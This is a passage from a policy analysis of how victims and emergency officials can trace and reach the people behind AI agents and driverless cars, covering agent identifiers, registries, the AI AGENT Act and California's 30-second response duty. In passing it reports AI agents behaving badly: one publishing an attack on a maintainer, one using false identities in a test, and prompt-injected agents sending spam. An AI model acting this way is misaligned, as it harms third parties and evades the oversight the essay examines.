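One night the agent malfunctions and fills a small hotel with false bookings. The hotel's manager sees the bookings but no PPID, and has to ask the booking site for it. If the site never requested one, the trace ends there. If it did, the manager or the site can send the PPID to the registry. The proposal allows a neutral third party to hold the sensitive records in escrow and release them only through due process of law, after an agent has caused harm. A court order may well take weeks, and by then the agent has finished. The manager finally receives the agency's name, but the proposal does not require the agency to name a contact or to answer within a set time.

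A registry could do better without giving up anyone's privacy. Since it holds the principal's identity, it could forward the manager's message at once and report whether anybody had answered. Each principal would have to register a contact who is on duty whenever the agent is active, and the registry would have to operate at night. The previous section raised the same possibility for drone owners. Shambaugh's offer to the operator of MJ Rathbun was similar, but he had to make it in public and hope that the operator would read it.

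Pairwise codes make it harder for victims to link their complaints. In Chan and colleagues' example, the deployer takes notice because several sites complain about the same ID. If every site holds a different code, only the registry can tell that the complaints concern one agent, so it would have to collect and compare them.

### Standards and legislation

The US standards agency, NIST, has begun with agents that work inside organisations. Its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents and invited comments until 2 April 2026. The project would include linking each agent to a specific user and recording the agent's actions under its own identity. The initial effort leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones a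 victim needs to trace, so it would not give an outsider a name or a human contact. It could still help outsiders considerably, though indirectly, because an operator with such records could search them when somebody calls.

Drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards, describe a scheme called Web Bot Auth for identifying agents that visit websites. The operator publishes a public key on its own domain, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. The website can then verify which domain the agent belongs to, which it can't do from the name the agent gives for itself. A companion draft lets the operator publish a card describing the agent, which can include contact details such as an email address. But the domain may belong to the company that supplies the agent, in which case the website still doesn't know who is using the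 agent.

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a government register of agent providers. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft in June and introduced the bill on 21 July, when the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. It is mainly a competition bill. Under the June draft, platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to let users appoint an agent to shop, post or manage settings for them. The agent's provider, including any individual who runs an agent for themselves, would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Providers might be able to vouch for their own compliance at first, and the FTC or an approved certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration.

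The draft would let users see a real-time record of what an agent had done for them and withdraw its authority through a mechanism that promptly informs the platform. Users, platforms and agents could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives no such right to a victim who is none of these. It requires no contact person and sets no deadline for responding. Registration would give the FTC a provider's name, and a victim who somehow reached the user could ask them to withdraw the agent's authority. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which acted through its own accounts rather than its operator's, fits the draft's definition poorly.

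Much of the infrastructure for tracing agents does not exist yet. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* points out that the privacy and security protections the draft bill depends on are not in place. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill as introduced would have NIST identify or develop standards for checking an agent's identity and registration status.

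### Surveillance and the loss of anonymity

An agent that handles someone's shopping, correspondence and reading could reveal a great deal about that person if every website recorded the same identifier for it. Chan and colleagues (2024) compare this to tracking by cookies, which let advertisers follow people across the web. Even without a name in the identifier, the times and details of an agent's activity could be enough to identify its user. Hackers could steal the database that links identifiers to users, and governments could force companies to hand it over. Companies might also use the information to rank customers and unfairly turn some away.

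Supporters of identifiers reply that most activity does not need one. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to people showing identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Chan and colleagues would start with identifiers for large financial transactions and services for contacting people. Pairwise codes prevent websites from matching their records, and escrow keeps names from people who are only curious. These are good protections against tracking by companies but weaker ones against a government, because the registry still lists who runs which agent, and legal process protects that list only where the courts are independent.

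Victims can also misuse names. Shambaugh found clues to the location and background of MJ Rathbun's operator but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt. Another victim might have published them, and they might have pointed to the wrong person. A registry that forwards messages without revealing operators' names avoids much of this danger, because most victims need the agent stopped before they need to know whom to blame. The registry itself could still misuse the names it holds.

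### Forged and borrowed identifiers

Software identifiers can be harder to forge than a drone's broadcast, since an agent can sign its messages with a secret key. Chan and colleagues consider three kinds of attack. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the recipient, which ordinary web encryption prevents. They might invent an ID and attribute it to a trusted company, which the company's digital signature would expose. They might also copy a genuine ID onto a different agent. To prevent that, the issuer has to bind the ID cryptographically to the agent's output, using existing methods for tracing the origin of photographs.

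A valid signature proves only who issued the ID, and the information in it may still be wrong. Chan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI had released new versions of its GPT-4 model without updating the document that described it. A contact's telephone number can also go out of date, and a victim would find out when calling for help. Someone would have to call the registered numbers periodically to check that they work.

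People can also lend their identifiers, and attackers can take over agents that have genuine ones. For example, an attacker who hides instructions in a web page might make the travel agency's agent send spam. The identifier would then lead to the agency, which did nothing wrong but can still switch the agent off. The identifier is therefore useful for stopping the agent but misleading as evidence of guilt, and Chan and colleagues warn against treating an ID as conclusive proof. A copied identifier is worse for the victim, because it leads to someone who has no control over the agent.

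### Agents that start other agents

If an agent starts ten others and each of those starts ten more, there are 111 instances, and a victim who reports one identifier has named only one of them. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, according to an investigation cited by Davis Wright Tremaine, so stopping the one that a victim noticed would have achieved very little.

Chan and colleagues propose recording each agent's ancestors and descendants in its ID. They imagine a user whose agent creates sub-agents at several companies and has them all make scam calls. The telephone company stores the calling agent's ID with the record of each call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could probably trace the network addresses through internet providers instead, so in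 this case the IDs would mainly save time.

The links are also easy to break. A user can copy the text of one session into a new one, and the deployer will see no connection. Users can also combine agents from two companies into a third system on a home computer, where neither company can detect it. Deployers could search for similar inputs from the same user, but this requires closer surveillance, which Chan and colleagues would reserve for high-stakes uses.

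Hadfield and colleagues want a system that can follow agents when they split, copy themselves or merge, whether they last 20 milliseconds or 20 years. An agent that lasts 20 milliseconds will be gone before anyone can call about it, so the contact for short-lived agents has to belong to whatever started them. The person who answers needs the power to stop all the related agents.

### Operators who never register

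Criminals will not register their agents, and many hobbyists won't either if it takes effort and nobody asks. When people download a model and run it at home, there is no deployer to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues the certificates that websites use for secure connections. This would make registration easy. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a domain, so a similar service for agents would issue identifiers with no known person behind them unless it also checked who was applying.

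Platforms could encourage registration by refusing agents that have no identifier. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act would let large platforms turn away agents whose providers had not registered. Chan and colleagues prefer a milder version, in which agents without identifiers keep access but can make fewer requests. They see an encouraging precedent in secure web connections, which became normal after browsers began to warn users about sites without them.

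The comparison is imperfect because a browser can detect that a website lacks a certificate, but a website often can't detect that a visitor is an agent. Puzzles designed to tell humans from machines have become less reliable as AI has improved. Refusing unidentified agents also gives them a reason to pose as humans. The agent in the AISI test already used false identities, so a rule against unidentified agents would not have caught it unless GitHub could also have detected that those identities were false. Davis Wright Tremaine points to a similar gap in the AI AGENT Act, which does not address agents that control a user's own browser and appear to the platform as that user.

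MJ Rathbun is a more hopeful case because it openly presented itself as an agent and its operator wanted it to contribute to real projects. If GitHub had required an identifier, the operator might have registered to keep the experiment going, and Shambaugh might have been able to message the operator on the first day. But matplotlib already refused code from agents without a human involved, and that refusal led to the attack, which the agent could still publish elsewhere.

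Refusing service should work best where a company already checks its human customers' identities, because an agent could not avoid the check by claiming to be human. Banks already make such checks, and telephone companies could do so before giving an agent a line. Hadfield and colleagues would add companies that rent out AI chips or synthesise biological material. These checks would cover some of the most dangerous activities, though an agent with a stolen account could still get through. They would not stop an agent that needs only a free account and somewhere to post. Its victim would still have to write to the hosting company's abuse address or, if the agent runs on a home computer, to an internet provider.

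## What remote staff can see and do for a driverless car

When a police officer calls the company named on a driverless car, the help available depends on who answers. At most companies, operations centre staff can watch the street through the car's cameras and suggest a manoeuvre, but they cannot steer, and the car's software can reject the suggestion. Other staff may only be able to end a passenger's trip or send out a crew.

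Much of the public detail comes from an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey. On 3 February 2026 he wrote to seven companies: Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which work on driverless passenger vehicles. Aurora replied on 17 February (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*) and the others had all replied by 26 March, but none answered every question.

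### Who might pick up

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's rules for driverless vehicles, distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers. A remote assistant gives a vehicle information, advice or new goals, or alerts it that it needs to stop safely. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates it in real time. The rules group both jobs with customer support and dispatching under "remote operations support", so a caller can't tell from that title what the person on the line can do. However, California separately requires certain powers to be available to emergency officials.

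Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, divides the work among four teams. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, describes Rider Support for passengers, Remote Assistance for the cars, an Event Response Team for collisions and dealings with the police, and Roadside Assistance for recovering cars in person. Across the industry, the powers look roughly like this:

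| Job | Mainly deals with | Power over the car |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Passengers | At Waymo, can end a trip so that the car pulls over |
| Dispatcher | The fleet | Can send cars to other places |
| Remote assistant | The car's software | Can answer questions and suggest a lane or path |
| Event Response Team (Waymo) | Police, firefighters, collisions | Can also authorise an officer to drive the car |
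| Remote driver | A car that is stuck | Can steer, brake and accelerate |
| Roadside crew | A car that is stuck | Can drive it away or have it towed |

A QR code on the window of each Waymo leads to a hotline for first responders. The Event Response Team can also talk to an officer through the speakers inside the car. A bystander who finds only the customer number may reach somebody who can look through the car's cameras but has to pass the problem to a colleague, which lengthens the wait.

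### A session from start to finish

A remote assistance session normally begins with a request from the car. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car approaching roadworks with an unusual pattern of cones may send a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. Waymo's system matches the request with an available assistant who has passed a test for that type of task. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, cars also send requests as an extra precaution when the software could confidently continue alone.

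Waymo's assistants do not watch particular cars while they wait for requests, and Tesla's cannot connect to a car unless internal software assigns them to it. This is a weakness for people outside the car, because a car that has stopped across a fire station's exit may not request help if its software detects nothing wrong. Tesla wrote that it uses remote assistance only when the car's software or a rider requests help, so a firefighter could not request it unless Tesla has a separate arrangement for emergency calls.

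Once connected, a Waymo assistant sees live pictures from the exterior cameras and a 3D image of what the car has detected around it. The assistant can also rewind the video to see how the situation arose. Zoox's assistants can see the software's planned next move and hear what the car's microphones pick up. Motional gives its staff no pictures or sound from inside the cabin. A live view of the street should make it easier to verify an outside call, since the assistant can check whether a reported fire engine is behind the car.

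Remote assistants can give anything from a one-word answer to a complete route. At the roadworks, the assistant might confirm which lane is closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or draw a suggested path. Motional's cars stop and send a proposed plan, which the assistant can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. Waymo's staff can also play recorded messages to people outside, including a request for a driver to back up and give the car more room.

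The software checks each suggestion against what the sensors detect at that moment. May Mobility wrote that its software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the assistant suggested rejoining the road, and the car did so.

Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of its cars' requests for help before an assistant answers. The rest typically take seconds, and the assistant then returns to a shared pool and takes a request from another car. An officer who calls back a minute later may therefore reach someone who has never seen the car.

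The software's ability to reject an assistant's input can also prevent a caller from getting a car moved. If the assistant agrees that a car should clear the fire station exit but the software finds no path it rates as safe, the car stays where it is. Waymo acknowledges that a car may stop despite an assistant's input and need a roadside crew to collect it.

### When the link drops

The companies have similar plans for a lost connection. The car brings itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. An Aurora truck, for instance, would pull off the motorway if no assistant responded to its request. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to stop. If a whole operations centre fails, Waymo's system reassigns its work to another. Zoox can also move sessions between centres, or take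 some robotaxis out of service if staff are too busy.

A car can be in a minimal risk condition and still block an ambulance. If the link is down, the remote assistant can't see the car or advise it, so the caller has to wait for a roadside crew unless the police can move the car themselves. Monthly reports required in California should eventually show how often this happens. Companies testing driverless cars there must report how long each immobilised car stood still, what staff tried remotely, who moved it, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or a police or fire station.

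### Remote driving as a last resort

Tesla's staff can do more for a caller than the other companies' assistants. They can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, unlock its doors and reboot its systems. If all of these fail, they may take direct control of a car that is moving at 2 mph or less, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. According to Tesla's letter, this lets them move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. The crew in the fire station needs this kind of help, and at 10 mph a car covers 30 metres in about seven seconds.

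Waymo has a limited tool for moving cars that have stopped on fast roads. A member of its Event Response Team can make the car move from the adjacent lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. In February 2026 Waymo wrote that staff had never used the tool outside training. The company says it has no remote drivers, though someone using this tool would come close to meeting California's definition of one.

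The other five companies wrote that their remote assistants do not drive the vehicles. Aurora presents this partly as a security measure, because hackers cannot remotely steer a truck that does not accept remote steering. The disadvantage is that if a truck gets stuck, staff cannot remotely drive it out of the way of the traffic behind it.

Koopman argued in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an assistant who supplies the colour of a traffic light is performing part of the driving task, even if the software remains in charge. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman also rejected the companies' position that staff who only give hints have no role in safety. The companies reply that the software checks everything it receives. This is a good answer when an assistant proposes a path, because the sensors can detect a cyclist on it. It is a weaker answer when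 the car has sent a question of fact, since the software may have sent it because its own answer was uncertain.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were extended, and Texas law required drivers to wait. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how a vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus.

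An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, uses the case to cast doubt on the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice. It also raises the possibility that the assistant had no US driving licence or was looking at outdated pictures. Neither seems likely to explain the mistake. The assistant worked in Novi, Michigan, rather than at one of Waymo's overseas centres. The car was standing still and the bus kept its stop arms out, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown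 the same thing.

Markey's office has a stronger case when it asks why the car followed the wrong answer. The published facts suggest that the software treated the "No" as final. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm any answer that would send a car past what might be a school bus. That would add a few seconds, which hardly matters when the car is empty, but the same rule would slow down an urgent request to clear a fire station exit.

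Software also explains some of Waymo's trouble with school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a software fault that could let cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus set off again before it had finished signalling. Waymo said it had updated the whole affected fleet by mid-November 2025, two months before the Austin case. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate, in a query covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents had occurred after the update. NHTSA still has to determine their causes, so it is unclear how many involved an assistant. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause for the January case when it published its account.

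The Austin case still matters for the design of a human contact. Fire crews want the person on the phone to be able to get a car moving, but one wrong word from a remote assistant sent a car past children boarding a bus. In Santa Monica, an assistant used the same kind of authority well. A Waymo had struck a child, who reported minor injuries, and stopped in the traffic lane. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

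### What the companies disclosed about their staff

Markey's office found wide differences in latency, the time that information takes to travel between a vehicle and the remote staff. The figures below are for one direction, in milliseconds (ms):

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case | Where remote staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not published | Not published | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | Michigan |
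| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back | Not published | Nevada |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published | United States |
| Tesla | Not published | Not published | Texas, California |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms overseas | Not published | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms | United States |

California regulators may learn more than the senator did, because the state requires a company that wants to run driverless vehicles to describe its average and maximum latencies and how it tested that its operations can cope with them.

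Waymo is the only one of the seven with assistants overseas. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines. They must hold a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office considers this an unprecedented risk because the rules of the road differ between countries. Waymo replied that it trains these assistants in local US road rules and reserves the most complex work for its Event Response Team, which is based entirely in the United States. Police officers can reach that team, but it makes up only part of the American half of the workforce.

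A licence is a reasonable minimum for someone who advises cars, but it does not guarantee correct advice. The other companies generally require a US licence, although Motional exempts a few employees who cannot get one because of a physical disability. Tesla requires three years with a licence, and Aurora requires five years of driving history.

Training and shifts probably have more effect on the quality of an answer. Motional trains its assistants for about 60 days. Waymo tests them separately on each type of request, retrains them every six months and withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts so that its trucks always have support. May Mobility's shifts last less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. A caller at five in the morning might reach someone near the end of a long shift, but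 the letters contain no error rates to show whether this matters.

Waymo (2025) had an outside company, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance. The auditors visited for several days to watch the staff at work, and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best practice. This is useful evidence about training and procedures, but the standard they used came from an industry consortium that includes Aurora, and we cannot tell from good procedures how often assistants give wrong answers.

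All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. May Mobility argued that such figures are not comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo called them trade secrets and added that the raw number of requests means little because the software resolves most of them before anyone answers. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, which would leave out requests that had no effect. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, points out that cars' requests can exceed the capacity of the staff, so this proportion would also help to show how much time assistants have left for outside callers.

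### Milliseconds and minutes

Network delay matters most when somebody is driving remotely, which Tesla alone among the seven companies lets its staff do. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, Tesla's limit, a car travels 1.3 metres in that time. If the picture takes 300 milliseconds to reach the driver and the command takes as long to return, the car travels 2.7 metres before it begins to respond, not counting the driver's reaction time. Tesla says its system checks connection quality before accepting commands, but it published no latency figure.

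Delay also matters when an assistant advises a moving car. At 30 mph, a car travels nearly 7 metres during May Mobility's worst-case half second, so the lane that the assistant recommends may no longer be clear. The car's software has to catch this. Markey's office notes that neither research nor a federal standard has established how much delay is too much for remote assistance. When the car is stopped, the assistant's thinking time usually adds more to the wait than the connection delay does. Waymo's average request takes "a matter of seconds". If that means five seconds, the extra tenth of a second each way to the Philippines accounts for 4 per cent of it.

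These differences are negligible for an outside caller. California's 30-second limit for answering emergency callers is 120 times Waymo's overseas delay and 60 times the longest delay in Markey's report. Markey's office and Waymo disagree about whether distance slows the connection, though Waymo's own figures show a longer delay overseas. Even if distance explains the whole gap, moving all of Waymo's overseas assistants to the United States would shorten each exchange between car and assistant by only a fifth of a second.

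Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how long a police officer took to move a Waymo at the scene of a shooting in Austin. He got into the front seat in about 30 seconds. He then needed nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to disengage the software and drive the car into a nearby parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

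## The legal duty to answer police and firefighters about driverless cars

Since 1 July 2026, companies that run driverless cars in California have had to answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. Legislators created this duty in 2024 through the bill AB 1777, which added section 38751 to the state's Vehicle Code. They were responding to concerns from public safety officials in San Francisco, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a June hearing. The duty falls on the manufacturer, which in California can also mean a company that fits self-driving equipment to someone else's cars. The manufacturer is usually also the operator in a robotaxi service. The section applies only to vehicles that run without a human operator on board.

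### Answering the telephone

"Emergency response officials" have the right to call. In FindLaw's copy of the section, current to January 2025, these include dispatchers, peace officers and first responders. The list is open-ended, so a city traffic warden might also qualify. Including dispatchers is useful because they can call while the fire engine is still on its way.

The company must keep a dedicated line open to these officials whenever one of its driverless vehicles is on a public road, and may not charge public agencies for it. As the section is written, an official doesn't need an emergency to use the line, so an officer could call about a car blocking a bus lane. The section defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services, but applies this definition to geofencing messages and manual overrides,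 not to calls.

A human must answer the call within 30 seconds. The section calls this person a "remote human operator", although "operator" usually means the company, and the person may be a remote assistant or a remote driver. A recorded menu doesn't count, nor does a receptionist who transfers the call a minute later. The company must "ensure" that staff answer every call in time, even on busy nights, so answering 95 per cent of calls in time would still be a breach. The duty was not yet in force in December 2025, when a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo during a blackout in San Francisco.

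The person who answers must also have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads". The section does not define this phrase. Read literally, it would include competitors' cars, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended. Even within one company, nobody can watch 3,000 cars at once. A workable reading is that the person needs a live map of the company's fleet and the ability to open any car's cameras. This would fix a weakness in ordinary remote assistance, where staff at some companies see a car only after software has assigned it to them. If a firefighter named a street corner, the person on the line could find the car there.

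### What the person on the line must be able to do

Under section 38751, the person who answers must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Because these powers are joined by "or", a company could argue that any one of them is enough. But the power to immobilise a car doesn't help a fire crew if the car has already stopped across the station exit. At a crash where somebody is trapped under the car, it may be the only power the crew wants. The section makes more sense if the person has all three powers, but its wording does not clearly require that.

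Making a car "move as directed" also fits poorly with most companies' systems, because the software can reject a remote assistant's suggestion. Tesla's staff can drive a stuck car at up to 10 mph, which is closer to what the section describes. Other companies may have to let an officer drive, which is only possible if the car has controls the officer can use.

The section sets no deadline for any of this. A company could answer in ten seconds and move the car twenty minutes later without breaking the 30-second rule.

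### The voice device in each vehicle

Each car must also have a two-way voice device, so that an official standing nearby can talk to a remote human without looking up a number. The official must be able to reach that person within 30 seconds of a request, and the person must have the same powers as whoever answers the telephone line. The device makes tracing almost unnecessary and identifies the car to the company, but the company cannot use it to confirm that the speaker is a police officer.

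The telephone line is still necessary because a driver in a fire engine fifty metres back can't use the device, and nobody should have to approach a car next to a burning building. If a car has a manual override, the company must also let police and firefighters use it in an emergency and train them to do so.

### Emergency geofencing messages

An official can use an emergency geofencing message to tell a driverless fleet to leave or avoid an area. The official can identify the area by address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary description, and can send the message by any commonly available means.

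Suppose a gas main breaks at a busy crossing. A dispatcher sends each company the location and an initial duration of 90 minutes, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and can extend the time if the repair takes longer. Each company has two minutes after receiving the message to issue a direction to its fleet. This is far more efficient than calling about each car separately, but section 38751 does not create a shared channel for all companies. According to the California State Assembly, six companies had permits to test without a driver, so the dispatcher might have to send the same message several times.

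California's Vehicle Code sets a two-minute limit for directing a fleet to leave an area, but there is no deadline for the last car to leave. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a press release, describes a duty to "direct their fleets to leave the identified areas within two minutes", which a reader could easily take to mean that the area must be clear by then. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* uses almost the same wording.

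A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so one that was more than a kilometre away when the message arrived could enter the area before the company was required to send it any instructions. A car already inside may be unable to leave because fire hoses or parked engines block its way.

In the same press release, the California DMV wrote that cars inside the zone must exit and no others may enter. It said violations could lead to the restriction or suspension of a company's permit, depending on the circumstances. It set no deadline for the exit. A company would presumably have a good defence if the emergency vehicles had trapped its car.

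Police and fire departments also need to set this up in advance. Once an official tells a company that they want to start sending these messages, the company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to provide the information they need. A fire department that first asks during a wildfire may not be able to send messages until after the fire is out. It could still call the dedicated line, and might be able to give the message by telephone.

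### Lighter duties for heavy trucks

Driverless commercial vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more don't need the voice device, and their companies don't have to give officials access to a manual override. The DMV can also renew or expand a company's permit without the certificate of compliance that section 38751 requires for lighter vehicles. These exemptions don't apply to passenger transport vehicles of any weight.

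The telephone line and the geofencing duty still apply to trucks. The DMV's regulations repeat the 30-second limit for the truck line but require certification on geofencing only for lighter vehicles. This could suggest that trucks are exempt from geofencing messages, but the Vehicle Code contains no such exemption.

An officer standing next to a driverless truck may therefore have to find a telephone number, while an officer next to a robotaxi could speak to the car. The exemption seems hard to justify for a stationary truck, which blocks more of the road than a car does and is harder to tow. Legislators did allow the DMV, in consultation with the California Highway Patrol, to write separate rules for trucks and emergency officials. Most of the resulting rules concern roadside inspections. A company has to explain how its truck will recognise an inspection, follow an officer's directions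 and reach the inspection area safely.

When a driverless truck in commercial service needs a detour, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires remote staff to follow directions from traffic control personnel as well as first responders. A worker directing traffic around roadworks therefore has some authority over the truck, though the rule doesn't give that worker a line that the company must answer within 30 seconds.

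### What California's regulations add

The California DMV finalized its new regulations on 28 April 2026. Its *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers companies that are still testing. The deployment rules adopt its requirements for remote staff and emergency plans, so the same duties continue when a company begins commercial service.

The regulations are looser than the statute in two places. They require the person who answers to have situational awareness of "the autonomous vehicle" rather than of every vehicle, so a company might let its staff look up the car after answering the call. They also require only that the company has remote staff with the power to immobilise or move the car, whereas the statute requires the person who answers to have that power. If an officer reaches a dispatcher in 20 seconds but then waits for a colleague with the right controls, the company has arguably met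 the regulations but not the statute. A regulation can't normally relax the statute it implements, so a company that relied on the looser wording would be taking a legal risk.

The regulations also require each company to publish a First Responder Interaction Plan, a manual for emergency crews dealing with its vehicles. California has required such plans since 2018, but the new ones are considerably more detailed. A plan must give the dedicated telephone number and the hours and roles of the remote staff. It must explain how to approach the car, tell whether the software is driving, check for passengers, disconnect the power and tow the car away. It must also include instructions for removing the car from traffic "independently or in concert with" remote staff, so crews have something to try if nobody answers.

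A company must give local police and other first responders the plan's web address at least ten business days before it starts driverless testing in their area, and must offer them regular training. It must also review the plan every year in light of incidents with emergency crews. If a change to the vehicle materially alters how crews should deal with it, the company must submit a revised plan before putting cars with that change on the road.

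The regulations also govern the remote staff directly. An assistant must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. During a traffic stop, the assistant must obey the officer and may not make the car move until a law enforcement officer directs it. This could cause trouble if police have stopped a car and a fire crew then needs the space, because the crew's request alone would not be enough and someone would have to ask the officer.

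Companies may assign a request for help only to an assistant they have trained and certified for that type of request. A remote driver needs an individual permit from the DMV, a licence held for at least three years and a good driving record, whereas an assistant needs only a valid licence. The DMV told the California State Assembly that foreign licences count, so Waymo could lawfully have its assistants in the Philippines handle emergency calls, but it has chosen to have a team in the United States deal with police.

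A company must monitor its connection to each driverless car over a redundant network and describe what will happen if the connection fails. The regulations also let officers issue notices of noncompliance for traffic violations, but a notice does not get the car moved.

### Texas, Germany and Great Britain

Texas began enforcing its own rules on 28 May 2026. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, a company needs state authorisation to carry goods or passengers commercially without a human driver. It must first give the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews. The state statute requires this plan to specify how people providing police, fire, ambulance, medical or other emergency services should interact with the vehicle.

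TxDMV's list of conditions for authorisation includes insurance, a recording device and the ability to reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. It does not set a time limit for answering the telephone or give any powers to the person who answers, so an officer depends on what each company has put in its plan. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 plans from 16 companies. Some companies may well provide the same service in Texas as in California. Waymo, for instance, puts the code for its police hotline on every car, wherever it operates.

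Texas helps officers trace a car's operator. TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), a handout for police, gives a website where they can check whether a vehicle or company is authorised, and a telephone number for help with vehicle records. The people who answer that number work for the state, so they may be able to identify the company but cannot control its car. Vehicles in personal use need no authorisation, so if a privately owned driverless car broke down on a Texas street, police might have no plan to consult.

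Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a technical supervisor, a human who can remotely switch off a vehicle's self-driving function and approve manoeuvres for it. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor can also order a different manoeuvre, but the vehicle must not carry it out if this would endanger anyone. The vehicle's keeper, normally its owner or the company that runs it, must ensure that somebody does the supervisor's job.

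Under the German Act, the supervisor must act "without undue delay" when the vehicle signals that its driving function needs switching off, and must contact passengers just as promptly after the vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition. But the duties listed in the Act start from signals sent by the vehicle, and they do not include answering a call from the police. An officer can deal with the keeper like any other vehicle owner, but the Act does not require the supervisor to speak to the officer within a set number of seconds. If a car blocks a fire engine without detecting a problem, the supervisor, who has the right controls, might not know about it.

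Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers license companies to oversee journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for the driving. The licensed operator has to detect and respond to problems during a journey. This could include answering the police, but the Act sets no answer time, and ministers must set most of the detailed requirements through regulations. In June 2025 the Department for Transport planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026. Before granting a permit for an automated passenger service, ministers must consult the emergency services likely to be substantially affected, which could then ask for a staffed line.

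| Place | Who must be reachable | By whom | How fast | With what powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A remote human aware of the fleet | Emergency response officials | 30 seconds | Immobilise the car, let an official move it, or move it as directed |
| Texas | Depends on the company's plan | Emergency services | No time among TxDMV's conditions | Depends on the company's plan |
| Germany | A technical supervisor | The vehicle; the supervisor also contacts passengers | Without undue delay | Switch off the driving function, approve or order manoeuvres |
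| Great Britain | A licensed operator | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Must respond to problems; details left to regulations |

Of the four jurisdictions, only California specifies by statute how long an officer should wait for a human. The German Act is clearer about how the supervisor and the software share control, since it specifies what happens when the vehicle's software classifies an order as dangerous. California's statute would be better if it covered this too, because a firefighter's instruction also passes through the vehicle's software.

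### The federal letter of July 2026

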